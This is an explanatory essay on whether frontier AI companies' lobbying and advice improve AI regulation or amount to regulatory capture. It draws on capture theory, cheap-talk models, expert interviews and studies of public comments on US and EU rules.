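# Frontier AI developers' influence on regulation: expertise or capture

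## Who makes AI rules, and what regulatory capture means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, which makes Gemini, and Meta, which owns Facebook. Since 2021, governments in the United States and the European Union have been writing rules for such models. The companies take part by advising officials, proposing wording, lobbying legislators, funding election campaigns and letting government staff test their models. People disagree about whether the public benefits from this. A developer knows things about its models that no legislator does, and a careful one may help turn a clumsy bill into a good law. But it also has money at stake in the result. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry shaping its own regulation to suit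 itself.

### Who writes the rules, and where a company can step in

In the United States, the states have moved first on AI rules. A state legislature passes a bill, and the governor signs or vetoes it. California matters most, partly because all four companies above are headquartered there.

Congress could preempt the state laws, meaning that a single federal law would block or override them. It has legislated against AI-generated deepfakes, but its plans for frontier models were still drafts in September 2026. The House draft proposes preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, while placing a duty of care on AI firms and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

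The president can act alone by issuing executive orders to federal agencies, but the next president can revoke them. The agencies also have their own powers. The Commerce Department controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which reviews frontier models under agreements with the developers.

In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, share the power to pass it, as GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture* notes. The EU's AI Act was made this way. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. A voluntary Code of Practice shows companies how to comply with that part.

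A rule goes through roughly six stages, and a company can try to influence it at any of them. It can put a subject on the agenda, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it asked the Trump administration for preemption of state AI laws. It can send wording to a legislator's staff while they are drafting a bill, and ask for amendments once the bill is public. If the bill passes, the company can urge the governor or president to sign or veto it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but the governor vetoed it. An enacted law usually leaves much of the detail to guidance and technical standards, on which companies comment. During enforcement, they can argue with the agency about what the law means, or go to court over it.

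Officials often want this help. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) writes that governments struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, and that even the experts they hire lack a company's working knowledge of how users behave, how engineers tune a deployed system, and how managers weigh one risk against another. So policymakers turn to the companies, which tend to describe the problem in ways that favour rules they can already meet. Dickinson, who is sceptical of technology-specific law in general, concludes that legislators should mostly hold back. One can accept this account of the knowledge gap without accepting that conclusion, since holding back leaves the companies' choices unsupervised.

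### What capture means

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. American oil companies, for example, had import quotas that cost the country $5 billion or more a year, when half that sum in cash would have suited them equally well. Stigler's explanation was that the refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the industry.

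His other main case was trucking. In the early 1930s, railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and states were setting truck weight limits. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat.

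Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later writers attached it and have used it loosely. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls the idea much abused and urges more careful definitions. Dal Bó's (2006) review of the field, *Regulatory Capture*, covers several routes of influence, including jobs that pass between agency and industry, lobbying by supplying information, and outright pressure. Dal Bó's definition, which Dickinson quotes, has a broad reading, in which capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Neither fits AI well. The broad reading counts all successful lobbying as capture, including lobbying for safety charities.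 The narrow reading leaves out legislatures, where most of the fighting over AI has taken place, and frontier developers compete with each other too hard to count as a monopoly.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss offer a more usable definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say capture occurs when an industry, by intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture does not require bribery. Officials may simply absorb the industry's way of seeing things, which the book calls cultural capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of capture in AI and notes that the process need not be corrupt.

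Carpenter and Moss also split capture by degree. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the public benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter express this in terms of a regulation's benefits (*B*), its costs (*K*) and the loss that capture causes (*C*). If a rule is worth having whenever it does more good than harm, capture is weak when *C* is smaller than *B − K* and strong when *C* is larger. For example, a rule with benefits of 10 and costs of 4 has a net benefit of 6. If lobbying destroys 2 of that, the rule is still worth keeping, but if it destroys 7, the public would be better off without it. By this definition, capture can be weak even when officials write a rule wholly to please an industry,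 as long as the public comes out ahead.

Capture can also either add regulation or weaken it. Stigler had in mind firms that *acquire* regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think the opposite has been more common in recent decades, with firms making rules less strict or less costly than would best serve the public interest. They call this corrosive capture, and preemption is one of their examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, so those banks no longer had to follow the states' stricter rules.

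### What would count as proof

According to Carpenter and Moss, showing capture requires stating the public interest in a form that an opponent could argue against, and showing that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. It also requires showing that the industry intended this shift and took action effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations of regulatory capture lack some of the evidence needed to prove it. A record of meetings shows that a company had access, but not what it asked for or whether anything changed. A campaign donation is an action and suggests a motive, but the politician may have held the same views before receiving it. An amendment that a legislature adopts at a company's request is stronger evidence, because the text has changed. But the change may serve the public interest, or the sponsor may have already planned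 it, and a single amendment is weak evidence of capture, which is supposed to happen consistently or repeatedly.

The fact that someone benefits from a regulation doesn't prove capture, because every regulation leaves somebody richer. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to open more of the broadcast spectrum. This suited the existing stations, and later scholars treated it as a textbook case of capture. According to Moss and Carpenter, there is essentially no evidence that the broadcasters exerted improper influence, and every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision. They also cite a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which an honest regulator of a complex industry has to rely on the firms for information. The resulting rules favour the firms but may still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

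The exchange of information complicates this further, because it is hard for regulators to get industry's expertise without its influence. Reiss (2014) objects that people who use the word "capture" condemn any close relationship between regulator and industry before examining its benefits. In Tai's formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, some lobbying only sways the regulator, while some also produces information that improves the rule. Industry in the model produces that information partly because doing so may sway the regulator.

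A fair objection to this standard is that almost nobody could meet it. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding and observes that Carpenter and Moss can't name one undisputed case. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, but even there they find proof of industry action elusive. They accept that their standard may cause scholars to miss some real capture. So if a company is not shown to have captured its regulator, that doesn't prove its influence was good. The claim that a careful developer's say in policy leads to better oversight needs its own evidence.

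### The baseline

Weak and strong capture differ in how a rule compares with no rule. To tell whether a company improved or damaged a rule, one must instead compare the rule with the baseline, which is the rule that would have existed without the company's input.

Suppose a state bill would require developers to get an outside auditor's approval before releasing a new model. A developer asks for an amendment under which the auditor publishes a report but can't stop the release. The sponsor agrees, and the bill becomes law. Whether the amendment looks like capture depends partly on what would have happened without it. If the governor would have vetoed the original bill, the baseline is no law, and the public has gained audits because of the amendment. If the governor would have signed the original, the baseline is a law that lets auditors block a dangerous model, and the developer has removed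 its strongest part. That starts to look like capture, assuming the auditors' power served the public and the developer knew it.

A company in this position will say that the bill would have failed without the change. Sometimes it will be right, but it matters who was responsible. If the governor was leaning toward a veto because the same developer had lobbied for one, the veto threat is part of that developer's influence and does not belong in the baseline. If the pressure came from a rival, the threat can stay in the baseline for judging that developer alone. Judging the industry as a whole would require imagining all of its lobbying gone, which is much harder.

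California's 2018 consumer privacy law is an example of the problem. Dickinson writes that a wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and that legislators, fearing voters would approve it, rushed through a statute to head it off. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the statute's requirements. Dickinson presents this as capture. It may well have been, compared with the initiative, but the statute still gave Californians privacy rights they hadn't had the year before.

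### Three positions and the rules in dispute

Some people argue that oversight of AI is better when a careful developer has a say in policy. Some critics answer that developers, even careful ones, use their access to weaken the rules. Others accuse developers of backing rules that are hardest on their competitors.

A single law could support all of them. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a rule may do more good than harm and still favour big firms: large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the US banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. So for each of the main rules and proposals below, the useful evidence is what a company said in public, what wording it asked for, and what became law.

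- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- July 2023: Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety and security.
- February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- May 2024: Colorado enacts a law on high-risk AI systems, which it replaces with a narrower one in May 2026.
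- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- July 2025: The EU publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
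- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first US state law specifically on the development of frontier models.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a safety and reporting law for frontier models.
- March 2026: The White House sends Congress recommendations for a national AI law.
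- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the House draft with three years of preemption.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to thirty days' access to new frontier models before release.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department requires export licences for certain Anthropic models.
- September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent auditors for AI systems.
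- September 2026: Senate negotiators circulate a draft with a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and preemption.
- December 2026: New York's RAISE Act is weeks away from taking effect, on 1 January 2027.

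## The case that careful developers make regulation better

Some of the companies that warn about AI also build it, and part of their defence is that they can do more good from inside the industry. The Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 commits the company to being at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic's main argument, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is that safety research requires work with large models, because many of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with large models will be able to prove it. The company would then sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could act.

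The influence claim goes further and holds that a careful developer with a say in policy leads to better oversight than there would otherwise be. The claim has three parts. First, developers know things that regulators don't. Second, a working safety framework, a developer's written plan for testing models for catastrophic risk and adding safeguards, shows that a rule is feasible. Third, a developer's support makes a law easier to pass.

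This case doesn't require leaving policy to the companies. Anthropic says that it has a "front-row seat" to the technology but that industry alone should not govern it. OpenAI similarly says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no single company should shape AI's future but that those building it should be open about the policies they want.

### What developers know

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account of how a developer's knowledge might improve the law. He writes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that what a technology will do is hard to foresee until it is too late to manage it easily. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best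 to test for it. A detailed law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the largest risks. So Anthropic asked for transparency first. Developers would disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and legislators could use that evidence to write stricter rules later.

By June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify stronger regulation. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models, and a government power to block any that posed an unacceptable risk. "Too early to regulate" is a convenient belief for a company, but Anthropic did eventually ask for more regulation, including rules that would bind its own models.

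Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a different plan for drawing on developers' knowledge. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a US standards body similar to FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with developers. Once it had enough expertise, it would write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. Hassabis therefore treats developers' help as something a regulator needs at the start but should later stop relying on.

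### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

A regulator who accepts these arguments must still decide how much to trust a company with money at stake. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called Amodei thoughtful and technically savvy but advised policymakers to keep a healthy scepticism, since Anthropic's soaring valuation might influence his views on policy.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from an adviser who knows more and wants something slightly different. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the listener acts without being able to check it. Crawford and Sobel found that only rough messages are credible, so the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

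To apply this to AI, suppose the strictness a rule needs, *s*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows *s* and the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to set the rule at *s*, while the developer wants it at *s − b*. Both sides know *b*, the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its own ideal.

Let *b* be 0.05. The developer can't credibly report *s*. If the regulator took its reports at face value, the developer would report 0.05 too little. If the regulator corrected for this by adding 0.05, the developer would take off another 0.05, and so on. The developer can credibly report a range instead, as long as it has no reason to lie when *s* is at the border between two ranges. A regulator who knows only the range will set the rule at its midpoint. So at a border, the developer's ideal rule, which is 0.05 below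 the border, has to be halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. This happens only if each range is 4*b*, or 0.2, narrower than the one below it. At most three such ranges fit between 0 and 1, because a fourth would need a negative width. The three widths are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which puts the cut points at 0.533 and 0.867.

With no advice, the regulator would set the rule at 0.5, and the expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. Three credible messages cut this to 0.016, so a mildly biased adviser removes about four-fifths of the error. The benefit shrinks fast as the bias grows:

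| Developer's bias *b* | Most messages that are credible | Cut points | Regulator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.533 and 0.867 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | none | 0.083 |

It matters a great deal that the developer is careful, because the closer a company's aims are to the public interest, the more it can credibly tell a regulator. If its aims are too far from the public interest, it can't credibly tell the regulator anything, however much it knows. But this calculation assumes that the regulator knows *b*, the distance between the company's aims and the public interest. In practice regulators have to guess, and every developer would like to be seen as careful.

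A developer's warnings against its own interest carry more information because the ranges are narrowest at the top. A company that prefers light rules has little reason to invent a case for strict ones. When the developer with a bias of 0.05 says that the public needs a strict rule, the regulator can narrow the right strictness to a range 0.133 wide. When the developer says that a light rule will do, the range is 0.533 wide. With a bias of 0.2, the only strong signal the developer can send is that the need is above 0.9.

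A warning doesn't always clearly run against a company's interest, though. Announcing that its model can find holes in every major operating system is also good advertising for a developer. And if a strict rule hurt a developer's rivals more than the developer itself, *b* could be negative. Then the company's calls for strict rules would be vague, and its admission that a light rule was enough would be credible instead.

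The result also assumes that the developer already knows the answer. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies an adviser who first decides what to find out and must spend resources to do so. In one version of the model, an adviser who wants a larger action can give more precise information when recommending one. By the same logic, a developer that wants light rules would have its most precise evidence when arguing for them, the opposite of the pattern above. Developers decide which tests to run on their own models, so this version may well fit AI better.

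One remedy for biased advice is to consult a second expert with the opposite bias. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modeled a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. They found that hearing both always helps when the experts have opposite biases, but never when they are biased in the same direction. By this reasoning, a panel of frontier developers that all want lighter rules is no more useful than its least biased member, while a safety group that wants stricter rules than the public needs would add information. However, the model assumes that both experts know the truth. A safety group that has never seen inside a developer may rightly suspect the developer of slanting its advice but be unable to correct it.

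Regulators could also gather their own information. This has a drawback in theory, since *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert's messages may become less informative when the listener has another source. Still, a regulator whose only source is the developer has no way to tell when the developer is misleading it.

Much of the difficulty comes from messages that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with the models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold evidence but can't lie. In those models, if a developer has test results and won't show them, the regulator can assume that they are bad. This works only if the regulator knows that the results exist. But in *The case for targeted regulation*, from late 2024, Anthropic wrote that AI companies were continuing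 to make progress on systems and results they had not disclosed. It added that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify whether a developer was following its own safety framework. A law that makes developers publish their test results, with some way of verifying them, would let regulators check part of the advice that developers give them.

### A rule that someone already follows

When a legislator proposes a new duty, somebody will say it is impossible or ruinous. A company that already performs the duty and is still in business is good evidence against both objections. Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to add stronger safeguards if a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping people make biological weapons. A year later Anthropic called such frameworks a prototype for regulation,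 and said its experience had shown that companies could comply and remain competitive.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise these frameworks and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, described the thinking in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Voluntary practices would serve as a floor for regulation if the political will for AI safety turned out to be strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it turned out to be weak. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care enormously about which precautions are feasible without slowing the industry down, so it is much easier for them to require what developers already do.

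The evidence supports this to a fair extent. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic and says the frameworks became a foundation for regulation. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish such a framework, New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January, and the EU's Code of Practice includes a similar commitment.

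Anthropic has also tried out a costly safeguard on its own products. In May 2025 it turned on protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky writes that, among other things, engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's systems and keep them cheap to run. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure that other companies offering Anthropic's models ran them too. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort. A legislator would want to know this before making classifiers compulsory, and it would be hard to learn without running them.

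But if officials mostly require what developers already do, developers' practices also limit what the law requires. Karnofsky says that no jurisdiction has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause in development under certain conditions. Legislators have instead adopted what companies found bearable, which is a requirement to write and publish a plan.

Anthropic's original policy implied that it would hold back its most capable models until it could protect them even against state-backed thieves. The company came to believe that it might never manage this alone, and in February 2026 it replaced the commitment with public goals and a promise to grade its own progress. It may well be right about the difficulty, since the research organisation RAND, which it cites, calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". But a legislator who relies on developers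 to learn which safeguards are feasible must also rely on them to learn which are not, and a company has an obvious motive to call an expensive safeguard impossible.

Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down on its own if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds. Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, but thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. A law with the same structure would put the same pressure on every developer, which is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer run the tests that trigger it.

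It is hard to say how much credit developers deserve for this progress. Karnofsky worked out the basic idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, before he joined Anthropic. Legislators could have taken the idea directly from METR. The companies contributed by trying it and showing that they could operate under it. That probably made regulation better than it would have been without them, but by less than the full value of the idea.

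### Support that helps a law pass

After the veto of SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the bill had failed to win over "a critical mass of stakeholders", and that it wanted to find a proposal that could. Amodei says the company later helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, explains lobbying as help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, rather than as persuasion or vote-buying. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. A lobbyist can supply research, draft wording and intelligence about how colleagues will vote, which lets a legislator do more on an issue where they both want the same thing. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it is useful only to a legislator who also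 puts in effort. Their theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which would make little sense if their main aim were to change minds.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, a careful developer can improve the law without persuading anyone. A state senator who wants a frontier safety law but has only a handful of staff gets a team of experts for free. But other companies can do the same for senators who want no law at all, and a developer that prefers one safety bill to another can help only that bill's sponsor. The bills with the richest backers then move fastest, even though each sponsor is sincere and nobody has done anything corrupt.

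The reaction to Hassabis's proposal shows how much industry support can achieve and why its value is hard to judge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the plan won praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it excellent and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that even David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who usually opposes anything resembling a licence, thought the idea had merit. The proposal won this support even though it could lead to mandatory tests, but Sacks also thought it better than having the government try to regulate frontier AI directly. Winning him over was a gain for the public if the alternative was no testing, but if the alternative was a government agency with its own powers, the developers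 may have united behind a weaker substitute.

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, so its endorsement can have influenced only the governor. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, announced the company's support in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The bills included SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed that month. Lehane said that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also argued that such laws show what workable safeguards look like and build momentum for a federal law. If so, a late endorsement may help later legislation more than the bill it supports.

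### Who else could supply the knowledge

The influence claim is weaker if regulators can get the same knowledge from people with less at stake. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in public comments to US agencies on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and mass-campaign letters. They used language models to extract the citations, sorted the commenters into six types, and compared how much evidence each type supplied in comments of equal length.

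Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation, and only individuals cited less. Comments from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

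Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work, either. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this comparison only as a lead for further study.

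They conclude that there is little sign of industry using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. This eases the concern about capture, but it also weakens any claim that rests on developers' superior knowledge, because little of that knowledge appears in these comments. The study can't settle the question. Its business category covers every company that commented, from any industry, and a cited website might be a detailed technical report or a piece of marketing. Counting citations also misses facts that only a developer has, since there may be no published source for them.

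Agencies appear to listen to businesses anyway. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001, comparing the changes between the proposed and final versions with what commenters had requested in almost 1,700 comments. Agencies seemed to change rules to suit business commenters but not other commenters, and business influence grew with its share of the comments. More recent work, which Tran and colleagues summarise, is less clear-cut. Love (2026) looked at 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

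These studies cover different rules and decades, so combining their results would be rash. But they give no reason to think that businesses get their way by supplying better evidence. Businesses may succeed because they know what a rule will cost them and can say so without citing a source, which would fit the influence claim. Or they may succeed because they send more comments and can afford to sue, which would not fit that claim.

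Outsiders can already supply much of what AI regulators need. Academics can review the research and criticise the methods behind a developer's tests, though they mostly work with models that anyone can use. Evaluators can measure dangerous abilities directly. When Anthropic argued for regulation in 2024, it quoted the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that had tested several companies' models and found that they could provide expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. Anthropic also cited a public coding test, on which the best score had risen from 2% to 49% in a year. An outsider with access to the models could have run that test too. However, evaluators usually need the developer's permission to access a model before its release.

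Former employees can explain how a company makes decisions, and they no longer need its approval to keep their jobs. However, they may still hold shares in it or have signed confidentiality agreements, and what they know can go out of date within months.

Developers remain the best source on unreleased models, incidents inside the company and the cost of running a safeguard. But a government can obtain much of this without giving them any say in the rules, by requiring them to report incidents and hand over test results. The case for giving developers influence therefore depends on willing participants also volunteering information that no regulator would have thought to request. This sometimes happens. A law could have made Anthropic disclose its danger thresholds and test scores, but probably not the pressure Karnofsky felt to conclude that its models fell below those thresholds.

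## The case that developers' influence weakens regulation

Critics think developers mostly use their access to weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A company can do this without defeating a bill, by asking legislators to wait for better evidence, exempt some models, accept voluntary commitments in place of duties, or put the duties on somebody else. The critics say that careful companies make many of the same requests, and that officials are more likely to grant them because they trust those companies.

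The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes "a swift and aggressive narrative attack" that casts AI regulation as anti-innovation and bureaucratic. It also describes a total reversal in the US federal stance. Dickinson agrees that the conditions favour capture, because there is a knowledge gap, the technology changes quickly, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

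### What policy experts see

Developers do much of their persuading in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who see some of it. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024 and were mainly about US policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American civil society groups and four with European ones. They did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing such models.

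They define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, and say it could produce a bad rule, uneven enforcement, or a badly designed regulatory system, such as one with an underfunded agency or a poor federal law that preempts state laws.

Most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three raised effects on competition. One feared exemptions for particular companies, and another feared that the industry would regulate itself. A researcher at a European think tank said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by broadening its exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The researcher said they had also tried to raise its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model counts as advanced.

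Another interviewee feared that duties would move from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them, such as a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model. The bank knows how it uses the chatbot, which is a reason to move duties to it, but only the developer can change how the model is trained.

Nobody thought that companies were trying to shape the system of regulation itself, but about a year later OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws. Companies are certainly pursuing preemption now, though whether it amounts to capture depends on how good the federal law is.

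The interviewees disagreed about why a company would support regulation. One thought some companies sincerely care about public safety. Another thought more selfish actors could co-opt even a sincere company's position. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. OpenAI, for example, argued in a 2022 white paper for EU officials that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk.

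The researchers showed each interviewee a list of channels through which an industry can influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, for example as a race with China | 15 | Bring in outside groups before drafting starts |
| Advocacy | Meet legislators in private or at dinners | 13 | Disclosure rules, stronger civil society groups |
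| Academic capture | Fund laboratories and supply computing power | 10 | Independent funding and computing |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models, publicise good uses | 9 | Reporting duties and monitoring |
| Status | Present their own staff as the real experts | 7 | Officials from more varied backgrounds |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles and co-host media events | 7 | Disclosure rules, stronger civil society groups |
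| Donations and gifts | Fund politicians' campaigns | 4 | Disclosure rules, stronger civil society groups |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall the work of a standards body | 1 | None yet |
| Information overload | Send an agency more than it can assess | 1 | Bring in outside groups before drafting starts |

Five more channels came up in three to six interviews each: people moving between jobs in government and industry, shared group identity, personal relationships, influence over auditors and standards bodies, and public relations.

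Developers can set the agenda for regulation before there is any bill to amend. When a company publishes its own safety framework, for instance, lawmakers may treat it as the natural starting point. Supporters of developers' influence count this as a success, but critics worry that lawmakers will never ask whether a different starting point would have served the public better. Wei and colleagues grant that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

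Their most general remedy is to build technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials depend less on companies. They make only modest claims for their other remedies. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough, and many thought that no targeted measure would work against influence through status or friendship. Consulting more groups also takes time, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months.

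Far more interviewees reported agenda-setting than information overload, but these counts reflect what people believe and don't show how much either changed a rule. The list may have prompted some answers, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. Wei and colleagues reply that most information about industry influence isn't public, that few people worked on AI regulation at the time, and that other interview studies had stopped turning up new themes by this size. They also acknowledge that they left out ways industry influence could benefit the public.

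Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion. The interviewees also did not agree on what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts fairness first could disagree about whether the same amendment was capture.

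### Information capture and cultural capture

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, but legal scholars worried about it long before governments tried to regulate AI. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argued that participants in American rulemaking have an incentive to supply too much information. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter them. A company with a large legal team can therefore overwhelm the agency with technical detail. As the file grows, Wagner writes, only the best-informed insiders can follow the agency's decisions. A small charity may give up reading the file, leaving fewer critics to object.

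The AI example is weak. The interviewee mentioned the many industry comments on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. Wei and colleagues say only that this could be a limited case of overload.

Tran and colleagues found few citations in businesses' comments on AI, but they compared comments of equal length, while Wagner's concern is the total volume. They also counted trade associations separately from businesses. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate, so companies may be leaving heavily documented comments to the associations that represent them. Tran and colleagues add that industry has a large advantage over other groups in the press, lobbying and congressional hearings, which their study does not cover.

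Companies can also overwhelm people in meetings with information. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, because they know the statistics better and can always produce more of them. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military on its own terms.

In cultural capture, officials come to think like the industry they regulate, so the industry doesn't need to overwhelm them with documents. Engstrom contrasts cultural capture with the classic account, in which a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large public in which each person has little at stake. The legal scholar James Kwak, who studied cultural capture in finance, described how officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks, and people of higher status.

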